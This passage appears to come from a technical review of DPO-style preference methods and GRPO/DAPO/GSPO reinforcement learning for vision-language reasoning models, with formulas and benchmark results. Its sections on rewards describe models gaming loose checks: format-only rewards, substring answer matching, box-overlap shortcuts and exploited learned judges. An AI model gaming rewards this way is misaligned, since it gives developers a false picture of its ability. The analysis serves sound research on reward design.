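A model can also learn to tell chosen from rejected responses without using the image. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. The version trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better, on MMHalBench, a 96-question test of whether a model describes things that are not in the image.

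The likely reason is that a model can often identify the rejected response from its text alone. The response may be vague or poorly organised, and learning to avoid such wording lowers the loss whatever the picture shows. In reasoning traces, an arithmetic slip or a missing answer is also visible in the text, but a perception error may not be. For example, a trace that takes an angle to be 46° and concludes 67° is as coherent as one that takes it to be 40° and concludes 70°, and only the drawing shows which is right. DPO could therefore improve a model's arithmetic without improving its reading of diagrams.

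The remedy in MDPO is a second set of comparisons in which only the image differs. The response stays the same, and the model compares its probability given the original image $m$ with its probability given a degraded image $m'$, made by random cropping:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \Delta(y_c \mid m) - \beta \Delta(y_c \mid m')\right)$$

The text is identical on both sides, so the model can reduce this loss only by using the image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also added an anchor term, $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_c - \delta)$ with $\delta$ set to zero, to stop the chosen response from becoming less likely. In the worked example, this term is 0.598 when the chosen log-ratio is +2 and 0.913 when it is −4, so it distinguishes two cases that DPO treats as equal.

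On MMHalBench, 58% of Bunny's original responses contained hallucinations, compared with 56% after DPO and 42% after MDPO. With 96 questions, sampling noise is about five points, so DPO made no detectable difference. MDPO's biggest improvement over DPO was on questions with a false premise about the image, where the average score rose from 1.50 to 4.17 out of six. Removing the image comparisons lowered the overall score more than removing the anchor. On AMBER, another hallucination test, Bunny mentioned 74.1% of the objects in the image with DPO but 67.4% with MDPO, so part of the improvement may come from saying less. All these tests concern descriptions and short answers, and the paper does not test multi-step reasoning.

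### Rejected responses that are too easy

The choice of degraded image made a large difference in these experiments. When Bunny was trained with unrelated images instead of crops, 40.7% of its responses on another test, Object HalBench, mentioned objects that were not there, compared with 27.0% when it was trained with crops. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that an unrelated image is too easy to recognise as wrong.

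*Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) analyses a wider problem caused by easy rejected responses. DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\beta(1-\sigma(m))$, where $m = \beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)$ is the margin. This weight shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already tells apart should have little effect on training. Zhang, Cai and colleagues argue that it shrinks too slowly. When $\sigma(m)$ is 0.8, the weight is still a fifth of its maximum, even if the rejected response is already so unlikely that the model would never write it. Lowering that response's probability further shifts probability towards whatever output the model already favours most, which they call the squeezing effect.

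The model was trained on 10,000 simple image captions and tested on 1,000 others. After ordinary DPO, the most likely token often held more than 80% of the probability. Calibration error, the typical gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.12 to 0.25.

Their method, CW-DPO, multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a "cooling weight" between 0 and 1:

$$w = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar{\ell}_r - \ell_{\mathrm{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

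Here $\bar{\ell}_r$ is the average log-probability per token of the rejected response, and $\ell_{\mathrm{floor}}$ and $\tau$ are settings. For example, with a floor of −3 and $\tau$ of 0.5, a plausible rejected response averaging −1 per token has a weight of 0.98, and a very unlikely one averaging −5 has a weight of 0.02. When the weight reaches zero, the rejected response drops out of the loss, which becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_c)$, the same as the anchor in MDPO. The cooling weight therefore also counteracts the fall in the chosen response's probability.

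Before this stage, a supervised stage trains the model on good captions and adds a mild penalty involving flawed ones, such as a caption with "women" where the picture shows men. According to the paper, the penalty keeps flawed captions from becoming too unlikely, but the printed formula applies it when they become too likely.

In the caption experiment, CW-DPO kept the top token's probability at 50% to 60% and calibration error at 0.08 to 0.10. In larger tests on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, again with captions as the preference data, the MMMU score was 70.2% before this training, 71.8% after SFT, 71.1% after DPO and 74.6% after CW-DPO. The CW-DPO score fell to 73.6% with a fixed weight in place of the adaptive one, and to 71.8% without the special supervised stage. The adaptive weight therefore accounts for about one point and the supervised stage for nearly three. The result supports choosing rejected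 responses with care, but it is indirect evidence about training on reasoning traces.

### The three losses in MPO

MPO, which the developers of InternVL3.5 and Skywork later adopted, deals with falling probabilities by adding two losses to DPO. Wang, Chen and colleagues define the total as

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_p + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_q + \mathcal{L}_g$$

The preference loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the DPO loss, with $\beta$ at 0.1.

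The quality loss $\mathcal{L}_q$ judges each response alone. It comes from a method called BCO, which treats the implicit reward as the output of a classifier that should label chosen responses 1 and rejected responses 0:

$$\mathcal{L}_q = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_c - \delta) - \log\sigma(-(\beta\Delta_r - \delta))$$

The first term has the same form as the MDPO anchor, but $\delta$ is now a moving average of recent rewards, which weakens the term's protection against a slow decline in rewards. With $\delta$ at zero, the quality loss is 1.15 for log-ratios of +2 and −3, and 1.25 for −4 and −9. If all the rewards fall gradually, $\delta$ falls with them. Once $\delta$ is midway between a pair's two rewards, the loss is 1.15 for either pair.

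The generation loss $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response, divided by the response's length:

$$\mathcal{L}_g = -\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|}$$

MPO's generation loss has no moving baseline and no rejected response to offset it. It raises the probability of every token in the chosen trace, including wording that also appears in the rejected trace, and this effect does not fade when the model learns to tell the two traces apart.

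MPO's use of a supervised loss looks odd, because Wang, Chen and colleagues blame SFT's weak traces on teacher forcing. They reply that the purpose of this generation loss is to keep good responses likely while the preference loss makes bad ones less likely. But all three of MPO's losses still train the model to continue given text, since they use fixed responses that the current model did not write. If teacher forcing were the main cause of weak traces, MPO should suffer from it as well. Unlike SFT, MPO also uses information from the rejected responses.

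### How MMPR was made

The training set, MMPR, has about 3.2 million pairs built from existing collections of image questions. The responses came from InternVL2 models, so they were close to InternVL2-8B's own outputs.

About 2.5 million pairs come from questions with a clear correct answer, in mathematics, science, charts and text recognition. For each question, Wang, Chen and colleagues sampled up to 32 reasoning traces and compared the final answers with the known one. They formed at most 15 pairs per question, each with a correct trace as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected. They counted traces without a clear final answer as incorrect. They left out general questions about photographs because the known answer is a single word or phrase, and an automatic check could reject a correct synonym.

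The chosen traces in these pairs are also shorter on average, at 300 tokens compared with 350 for the rejected ones. The longest rejected trace has 4,097 tokens, about twice as many as the longest chosen one. A model can therefore learn from the pairs to stop in time and state an answer, apart from anything it learns about solving problems. Since the preference depends only on the final answer, a chosen trace may contain faulty steps.

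The other 750,000 pairs come from questions without a checkable answer. The chosen response is one that a model generated with the image. To make the rejected response, the developers kept the first half of the chosen one and had the model complete it again without the image. If the original describes a woman sitting in a park, the new ending is more likely to invent details of her surroundings. This method, called DropoutNTP, encourages the model to use the image, much as MDPO does, although text generated without the image may have a recognisable style that the model can learn to detect without using the image.

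Cutting off half of the response worked best. InternVL2-8B hallucinated in 40.6% of its MMHalBench responses before training, and in 31.3% after training on pairs that kept the first half of the response. Keeping three quarters gave 36.5%, and keeping only a quarter gave no improvement. The paper's explanation matches the one for MDPO's images. A response written almost entirely without the image is too obviously bad, while one with only a short ending written without it differs too little from the original.

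### The same responses used for SFT and for MPO

In the central experiment, Wang, Chen and colleagues compared SFT with MPO by training one copy of InternVL2-8B to reproduce the chosen responses in MMPR and another with MPO on the full pairs of chosen and rejected responses. They tested each copy both when it answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning. The benchmarks included MM-Vet, which has open-ended questions that combine several visual skills, and POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in an image.

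| Test | Before: direct | Before: trace | SFT: direct | SFT: trace | MPO: direct | MPO: trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3CoT | 59.3 | 57.0 | 63.9 | 67.8 | 77.2 | 79.2 |
| MathVista | 58.3 | 56.8 | 62.7 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| MM-Vet | 54.2 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 56.2 |
| POPE | 86.9 | 82.9 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 87.0 | 88.1 |

MPO did better than SFT in all eight comparisons, but SFT still reversed the gap between traces and direct answers on the two reasoning tests. After SFT, the model scored 3.9 points higher with traces than with direct answers on M3CoT and 1.5 points higher on MathVista. A model trained with the supervised loss can therefore benefit from its traces, at least when the training traces resemble its own writing. On MM-Vet and POPE, the model still did worse with traces than with direct answers after SFT, by 0.9 and 2.5 points, but it did better with traces on both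 after MPO.

MPO beat SFT with traces by 11.4 points on M3CoT and 2.8 on MathVista. The M3CoT result is weaker evidence of general reasoning because MMPR was built partly from M3CoT's training questions, so the test measures performance on familiar kinds of problem. On MathVista, SFT achieved nearly three quarters of MPO's improvement, and the 2.8-point difference is not far above the noise expected on 1,000 questions.

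Besides using a different loss function, the MPO copy trained on the rejected responses, which gave it about twice as much text and let it learn from the model's own mistakes. This is an advantage of preference optimisation, since developers who sample several responses get failed ones with little extra work. But the experiment cannot separate the benefit of this extra information from any harm done by the supervised loss.

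The paper's headline gain of 8.7 points on MathVista comes from comparing direct answers before training with reasoning traces after it. With the same answer format before and after, MPO added 10.2 points to traces and 6.2 to direct answers. On M3CoT, direct answers improved by 17.9 points, so much of what the model learned did not depend on writing out the steps.

MPO also raised InternVL2-8B's score from 20.4% to 25.7% on MathVision, which was not among the training sources. On the vision-only version of MathVerse, the score rose from 20.4% to 25.0%, but MMPR shares sources with MathVerse, including Geometry3K and GEOS. The 76-billion-parameter InternVL2 improved from 23.7% to 30.6% on MathVision and from 67.5% to 70.9% on MathVista. Wang, Chen and colleagues say that the larger model benefited more, but it did so on only three of the seven reasoning tests. They did not report an SFT version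 of the larger model, so the methods can be compared directly only on the 8-billion-parameter model.

### What the supervised loss contributes

To find out which part of MPO mattered, Wang, Chen and colleagues trained InternVL2-8B with ten preference methods on pairs from M3CoT alone, then added the supervised loss to five of the methods. In the table, cDPO and RobustDPO are versions of DPO that allow for mislabelled pairs, AOT compares whole distributions of rewards, and BCO is the quality loss used alone. All scores are accuracies on M3CoT.

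| Method | Direct | Trace | Direct, with supervised loss | Trace, with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 75.8 | 72.7 | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| RobustDPO | 75.1 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 78.0 |
| AOT | 76.7 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 78.0 |
| cDPO | 76.2 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 74.2 |
| BCO | 78.1 | 78.4 | 77.4 | 78.4 |

Without the supervised loss, answers with reasoning traces scored between 3.1 points below and 0.6 points above direct answers. With it, they scored 1.0 to 2.6 points above. The paper concludes that the supervised loss is the key to better reasoning with traces.

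That conclusion is too strong for the accuracies. Plain DPO had already raised trace accuracy from 57.0% to 72.7%, compared with 68.5% for SFT alone, but it had not made traces more useful than direct answers. Adding the supervised loss improved plain DPO by 6.2 points and helped the other methods less or not at all. BCO reached 78.4% with traces whether or not the loss was included, and cDPO became less accurate both with traces and with direct answers when it was added.

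The supervised loss may have helped so much because plain DPO produced many unusable responses. If 16.4% of plain DPO's M3CoT responses were unreadable and all of them counted as wrong, the model was right on 87% of the rest. The same calculation for DPO with the supervised loss gives 79%. Unreadable responses probably cluster on hard questions, so the 87% overstates plain DPO's accuracy, but the comparison suggests that the supervised loss mainly helped the model finish its reasoning traces and did less to correct the reasoning in them.

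The size of the gap between traces and direct answers is also a poor guide to quality. ORPO, which includes a supervised loss and has no reference model, had the largest gap in favour of traces, at 7.3 points, but only because its direct answers were weak, at 66.6%. Its traces scored 73.9%, below those of most other methods. TR-DPO, which updates the reference model every few steps, had the worst gap, with 75.9% for direct answers and 66.8% for traces. Wang, Chen and colleagues infer from these two results that the reference model should be kept and left frozen. Updating it resets the log-ratios, which would allow the chosen response to keep losing probability without the KL penalty reflecting the cumulative drop.

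MPO reached 79.1% with traces, only 0.2 points more than DPO with the supervised loss. When the developers repeated the comparison using all of MMPR, DPO with the supervised loss scored higher on M3CoT (80.4% to 79.2%), while MPO scored higher on MathVista (67.0% to 66.4%) and MathVision (25.7% to 23.4%). Most of MPO's benefit therefore comes from combining DPO with a supervised loss, and the quality loss makes a smaller difference that varies with the test.

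Training settings mattered at least as much as these choices. A learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ gave the best results on M3CoT, while a rate ten times lower brought only moderate gains and a rate ten times higher caused a steep drop. Accuracy also rose steadily as the number of preference pairs grew from 10,000 to 100,000, even though all of them came from the same 7,861 questions.

### LLaVA-Reasoner

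Evidence from outside the InternVL project suggests a smaller role for DPO. In *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied SFT and then DPO to LLaVA-NeXT-8B. For SFT, they collected 193,000 traces from GPT-4o by giving it the image, the question and the correct short answer.

This stage tested whether models reason badly because their training data lack reasoning traces. Before it, the model averaged 65.5% on eight tests when it answered directly and 62.7% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Training on short answers raised these figures to 71.1% and 65.6%, which widened the gap. Training on GPT-4o's traces raised them to 69.7% and 73.2%, and training on both kinds of data raised them to 72.8% and 74.4%. The loss function was the same each time, and writing out the reasoning helped only when the training data contained traces.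 These results support missing data over teacher forcing as the explanation for bad reasoning.

For DPO, the model trained on the mixture wrote 32 responses to each question. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues kept the questions it answered correctly between 25% and 85% of the time, to exclude those that were too easy or too hard, and paired correct traces with incorrect ones. This gave 64,800 pairs on charts, everyday knowledge and mathematics. They also found that truncating every response to 90 tokens helped. GPT-4o's traces were most often about 100 tokens long, so many of the truncated responses must have ended before the final answer, leaving the model to learn from the opening steps.

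The paper reports a gain of 1.1 points with traces, but the averages in its results table give 0.9, from 74.4% to 75.3%. The score for direct answers rose by 0.2 points. Scores improved on seven of the eight tests, although the preference pairs covered only some of the tests' subjects. The MathVista score rose from 50.6% to 52.1%, and the score on MMMU, which was not among the eight, rose from 40.1% to 42.6%.

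Several things could explain why DPO added so little here when MPO beat SFT by 11.4 points on M3CoT. MMPR had about 50 times as many pairs, and M3CoT was close to the MMPR data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which brought only moderate gains in the MPO experiments. The results are closer on MathVista, where adding DPO after SFT gained 1.5 points and using MPO instead of SFT gained 2.8.

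Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also used the trained model to choose among answers. They ranked sampled responses by the implicit reward from the derivation, which is the log-ratio between the model after DPO and the model before it. Picking the highest-ranked response improved accuracy on ChartQA, A-OKVQA and MathVista. The same ratio can be computed for single tokens. In one chart question, it dropped sharply where the response had written "Beef" for a bar labelled "Lamb". In this case, training on preferences based on final answers had made the reward sensitive to a perception error, though the few printed examples do not show how often that happens.

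### Separate weights for description and reasoning

DPO scores a response as a whole, although the response may describe the image well and reason badly, or the reverse. *HiPO* (2026) raises this objection for text-only models and scores the clarification of the question, the reasoning and the answer separately. *Fine-Grained Preference Optimization Improves Spatial Reasoning in VLMs* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the score for questions about the positions, sizes and distances of objects in photographs.

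Their method, fDPO, splits each response into a description and a reasoning part and gives each its own $\beta$. Automatic scores measure how much better the chosen response is on each part. A softmax turns the two differences into weights $w$ that add up to one, and each part then receives

$$\beta_s = \beta\,[1 + \alpha(2w_s - 1)]$$

The best settings were $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the weights respond to the score differences. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher on description and 3 points higher on reasoning, the weights are 0.23 and 0.77. A base $\beta$ of 0.1 then becomes 0.084 for the description and 0.116 for the reasoning. Training concentrates a little more on the part where the two responses differ most, which was usually the reasoning.

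Shen, Liu and colleagues trained models of two sizes and tested them on SpatialRGPT-Bench. The benchmark has qualitative questions, such as which of two objects is taller, and quantitative questions, which require a measurement or direction. A numerical estimate counts as correct if it is within 25% of the true value.

| Model and training | Qualitative (%) | Quantitative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, SFT | 69.4 | 30.7 |
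| 4B, SFT then DPO | 79.2 | 56.6 |
| 4B, SFT then fDPO | 87.3 | 66.8 |
| 8B, SFT | 79.7 | 37.1 |
| 8B, SFT then DPO | 91.4 | 68.2 |
| 8B, SFT then fDPO | 95.5 | 77.3 |

DPO added 26 points to the smaller model's quantitative score and 31 to the larger one's, far more than in LLaVA-Reasoner. However, the preference stage also added 400,000 response pairs to the 400,000 traces used in supervised training. The responses came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, a search procedure that combined several models, and the supervised model itself. An automatic scorer with access to depth maps, which show how far each part of the scene is from the camera, picked the best and worst of eight candidates. Another 100,000 pairs differed only in the conclusion, such as 11 metres against 10. DPO here transferred knowledge from stronger models and from depth measurements. Unlike the MPO experiment, Shen, Liu and colleagues'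 study did not test SFT on the same chosen responses.

The comparison between DPO and fDPO is better controlled, because both followed SFT and used preference pairs from the same source. fDPO's separate weights added 4.1 points to the 8B model's qualitative score and 9.1 to its quantitative score. GPT-4o helped to score the training candidates and also judged the qualitative test answers, so a model could have raised its qualitative score by matching GPT-4o's preferences. The quantitative gain is more trustworthy because GPT-4o only extracted the numbers on those questions.

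## Reinforcement learning with GRPO

GRPO samples new responses from the model throughout training, whereas DPO and MPO use responses collected beforehand. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for a text-only model that solved mathematics problems. GRPO simplifies the older proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which needs a second network, typically about as large as the model being trained, to predict how much reward a response will earn. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average score of several responses to the same question.

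### One update from start to finish

An update starts with a question $x$, which for a vision-language model includes the image. A frozen copy of the current model, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, generates a group of $G$ responses $o_1, \dots, o_G$. Suppose it generates eight responses to the triangle problem and two of them end in the correct answer, 70°. A rule gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six 0.

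The next step turns rewards into advantages, which measure how each response did compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. The correct rollouts each have an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and the incorrect ones −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Other groups of eight give these values:

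| Correct rollouts out of eight | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A lone success counts seven times as much as each success in a group with only one failure.

Training then changes the model's parameters $\theta$ to increase an objective that has one value for each token, averaged over each response and then over the group. For token $t$ of response $i$, the value is

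$$J_{i,t}(\theta) = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, it removes the incentive to raise the probability of a token in a correct rollout by more than 20%, or to lower the probability of a token in an incorrect rollout by more than 20%. The minimum makes this limit one-sided, so if a token in a correct rollout has become 30% less likely, the update can still raise its probability.

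The last term is the KL penalty, which *DeepSeekMath* estimates token by token as

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

where both probabilities are for that token. The estimate is zero when the two models agree. If training has raised a token from 0.5 in the reference model to 0.8, it is 0.095, and DeepSeek's $\beta$ of 0.04 reduces that to 0.004.

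DeepSeek sampled 64 responses to each question and made a single update before sampling again, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping never takes effect. The reward part of the gradient is the same as in SFT on the model's own responses, except that each response is weighted by its advantage, which is negative for wrong responses. *DeepSeekMath* tested these differences on a text model with 1.3 billion parameters. Training on correct responses from the current model worked clearly better than training on correct responses from the starting model, but only later in training, when the two models had become more different. GRPO, which also made poor responses less likely and used graded rewards, did better still.

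All the tokens in a response share one advantage. If one of the two correct traces reached 70° using an exterior angle of 110° that isn't in the drawing, the tokens describing that invented angle still receive +1.73. If another trace describes the figure correctly but contains an error in the last subtraction, all its tokens receive −0.58. Over many rollouts, steps that usually lead to right answers should become more likely relative to steps that seldom do, but a single group isn't enough to distinguish them. DeepSeek also tried rewarding each step, using scores from a second model, and got better results than with a reward only at the end.

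### Why a weak model learns little

If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The question then contributes no gradient except through the KL penalty. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls the all-wrong case an "optimization dead zone", because the questions that most need a new approach supply no signal.

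How often every attempt at a question fails depends on the model's chance of success. A model that solves a question 25% of the time fails all eight attempts 10% of the time. At a 5% success rate the figure is 66%, and at 2% it is 85%. Sampling 64 rollouts instead of eight would cut the 85% to 27%, but would take eight times the compute. SFT doesn't depend on the model's success rate in this way, since a written solution supplies a gradient however unlikely the model was to find it.

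Results on small models fit this account. Yu and colleagues found that GRPO raised the average score on four mathematical benchmarks by 1.1 points for Qwen2-VL-2B, the weakest of their four models, and by 5.3 to 6.6 points for the other three. They suggest that a first stage of SFT helps weak models mainly by getting them to produce enough correct rollouts for GRPO to use.

A weak model can also be rewarded for format instead of correctness. Yu and colleagues' reward gives 0.1 for correct format alone. Suppose all eight answers are wrong but two use the required markers. Those two receive 0.1 and the rest receive 0. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these rewards into advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if two answers had been correct. The small weight on format makes no difference in such a group, so a model that rarely solves anything spends much of its training learning the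 format.

### What the rewards check

GRPO reinforces whatever the reward measures. For questions about images, that is usually whether the final answer is correct. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for an answer equivalent to the known one and 0 for any other. Equivalence can be hard to check, because the same number may appear as a fraction, a decimal or a formula. The paper on DAPO, a variant of GRPO, rewrites its text-only mathematics questions so that every answer is an integer. A question with an answer of the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$ would ask for $a+b+c$ instead. This makes checking easy, but a wrong solution can pass, because $(3+\sqrt{2})/5$ and $(2+\sqrt{3})/5$ both give 10.

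*Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (Amjith, 2026) uses a looser check, which accepts a final answer if it contains the known answer as a substring. This means "woman" is accepted when the known answer is "man", and "14" when it is "4".

Option letters are easy to compare but also easy to guess. A model choosing at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, and 90% of its groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers. Multiple-choice questions therefore usually produce the differing rewards that GRPO needs to learn, but the rollouts it reinforces may be correct only by luck.

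Format rewards check for the markers around the trace and the answer, so an empty or irrelevant trace can satisfy them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which deals with text-only models, omits format rewards because they can hinder exploration. Amjith's reward also required at least one sub-question with its own answer before the final answer. On 500 questions from A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 52.2% after this training and 51.6% after GRPO on direct answers, a difference of three questions. The training also taught the model to produce sub-questions where they lowered its accuracy. On CLEVR, which shows simple geometric objects, it scored 81.0% when it asked sub-questions and 97.6% when it answered directly.

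For questions about where something is, developers can reward the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Two 10-by-10 boxes, one shifted sideways by 2, share 80 units of area out of 120 and score 0.67. A model asked to find the cup nearest the door can earn this reward without comparing distances if that cup is usually the largest in the picture, because it can draw a box around the largest cup.

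Open-ended questions need a learned judge, another model that scores the response. Asked what a sales chart implies, a model might list growth, decline and seasonal swings in one long answer, and a lenient judge would accept it because one of them is right. *DAPO* (2025) rejects learned judges because models learn to exploit their mistakes, and Wang, Guo and colleagues point to the judges' cost and limited ability. Chen and colleagues got better results on Qwen2.5-VL-3B when they added a reward model to their rule-based rewards, so a judge can help despite its errors. But a rising reward does not prove that reasoning has improved. In some of Yu and colleagues' runs, the reward rose while benchmark accuracy fell.

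### DAPO and GSPO

DAPO, a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, first applied ordinary GRPO to the text-only Qwen2.5-32B. The trained model scored 30% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same base model. The paper traced the shortfall to several features of the algorithm.

DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. With a 20% upper limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to only 0.012 before clipping stops the gain, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. Unlikely tokens that might start a new line of reasoning therefore gain probability slowly, and the rollouts become nearly identical, a problem known as entropy collapse. If a token gained the maximum each time, it would need 16 rounds of sampling to get from 0.01 to 0.5 with the 28% limit, compared with 22 with the 20% limit.

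Response length caused two more problems. GRPO averages the loss within each response first, so a token in a 1,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token response, and long stretches of gibberish in a wrong answer incur little penalty per token. DAPO instead averages over all the tokens in the group. GRPO would also mark a response that reaches the length limit as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. DAPO uses a gradual penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480.

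DAPO uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. This makes each update more informative, but it skips the questions the model cannot solve. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) modifies this step by giving larger advantages to harder questions.

The developers added the changes one at a time, with these scores on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 runs:

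| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| Ignoring responses cut off at the limit | 36 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Gradual length penalty | 41 |
| Averaging over all tokens | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, although the size of each gain might have been different if the changes had been added in another order. DAPO also drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to write long traces has to move far from its starting point. The comparison does not list this change separately.

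Comparisons of DAPO and GRPO on vision-language models have given mixed results. Wang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on about 39,000 questions. On the 3B model, DAPO averaged 52.4% and GRPO 47.9%. GRPO did better on the 7B model, averaging 58.8% to DAPO's 55.0%, and the DAPO run collapsed in its later stages. Their GRPO runs also used the higher clipping limit, so the limit cannot explain either difference. Yu and colleagues used different training data and benchmarks. They found DAPO 1.8 points ahead of GRPO on the same 7B model, and also ahead on two of their three other models.

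Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which Zheng, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba proposed in 2025, changes the ratio itself. GRPO gives one reward to a whole response but computes and clips a separate ratio for each token. Each of these ratios rests on a single sampled token, so it is noisy, and the noise builds up over a long trace. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, because an update can change which parts handle a token and make its probability jump. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response:

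$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

If each of 300 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 20 times more likely. Taking the 300th root gives 1.01 again, which makes responses of different lengths comparable. GSPO then clips or keeps the response as a unit. Its clipping range is much narrower than GRPO's because an average over a response varies less than the ratios for single tokens. GSPO makes training steadier, but it uses the same advantages as GRPO, so it doesn't help with groups in which every answer is wrong.

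### A variant that backfires

*Perceive-to-Reason* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which DAPO did much worse than GRPO. The method uses one vision-language model in two roles. The "Perceiver" draws boxes around the parts of the image that matter for the question. The "Reasoner" then answers the question using the image with the boxes marked, together with enlarged crops.

Training alternates between the roles. When the Perceiver is learning, it proposes eight sets of boxes for a question, and a frozen copy of the model answers once with each set. A set earns a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so nobody has to draw the correct boxes by hand. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B this way on 10,000 examples and tested it on V-Star, whose questions are about small details in large photographs.

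With DAPO, the number of boxes fell quickly during the Perceiver's training and settled at one. V-Star's spatial questions typically ask where two objects are relative to each other, and a single box seldom captures both. The model scored 85.8% on these questions after DAPO and 94.7% after GRPO. The untrained model scored 85.5% with ordinary step-by-step prompting and no boxes. The spatial part has only 76 questions, so the gap between the two methods is about seven answers, but the collapse to one box gives a clear reason for it.

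Li and colleagues suspect that the cause is DAPO's lack of a KL penalty. In their GRPO runs, the penalty kept the model close to its original habit of drawing several boxes. They did not test this separately, and DAPO differs from GRPO in several other ways. Running DAPO with the penalty restored would show whether they are right. The reward probably contributed too, because it depends only on the answer, so a second box adds nothing to the reward when one is enough to answer a training question.

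### New ability or better reliability

GRPO can reinforce a correct response only after the model has produced one. Researchers therefore disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do. An early result in *DeepSeekMath* hinted at greater reliability. On two text benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the most common answer among several samples but left pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k samples, unchanged.

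Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the full case for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per question. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts per problem solved about 9% more problems before training than after it.

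Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a model solves question A 30% of the time and question B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Its average pass@1 has risen from 16% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

For their visual test, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on the Geometry3K problems and tested it on parts of MathVista and MathVision, with the multiple-choice questions removed. As with the text models, the original model was ahead at large k. To check for lucky guesses, they read the traces for the hardest solvable problems, those with success rates below 5%. Seven of eight such problems had at least one correct trace, both before and after training. The test covered only one model trained on a narrow set of geometry problems, so it gives little evidence about training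 on more varied images.

The paper's detailed figures for text models are less one-sided than its summary. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others and on the easier MATH500.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
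| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

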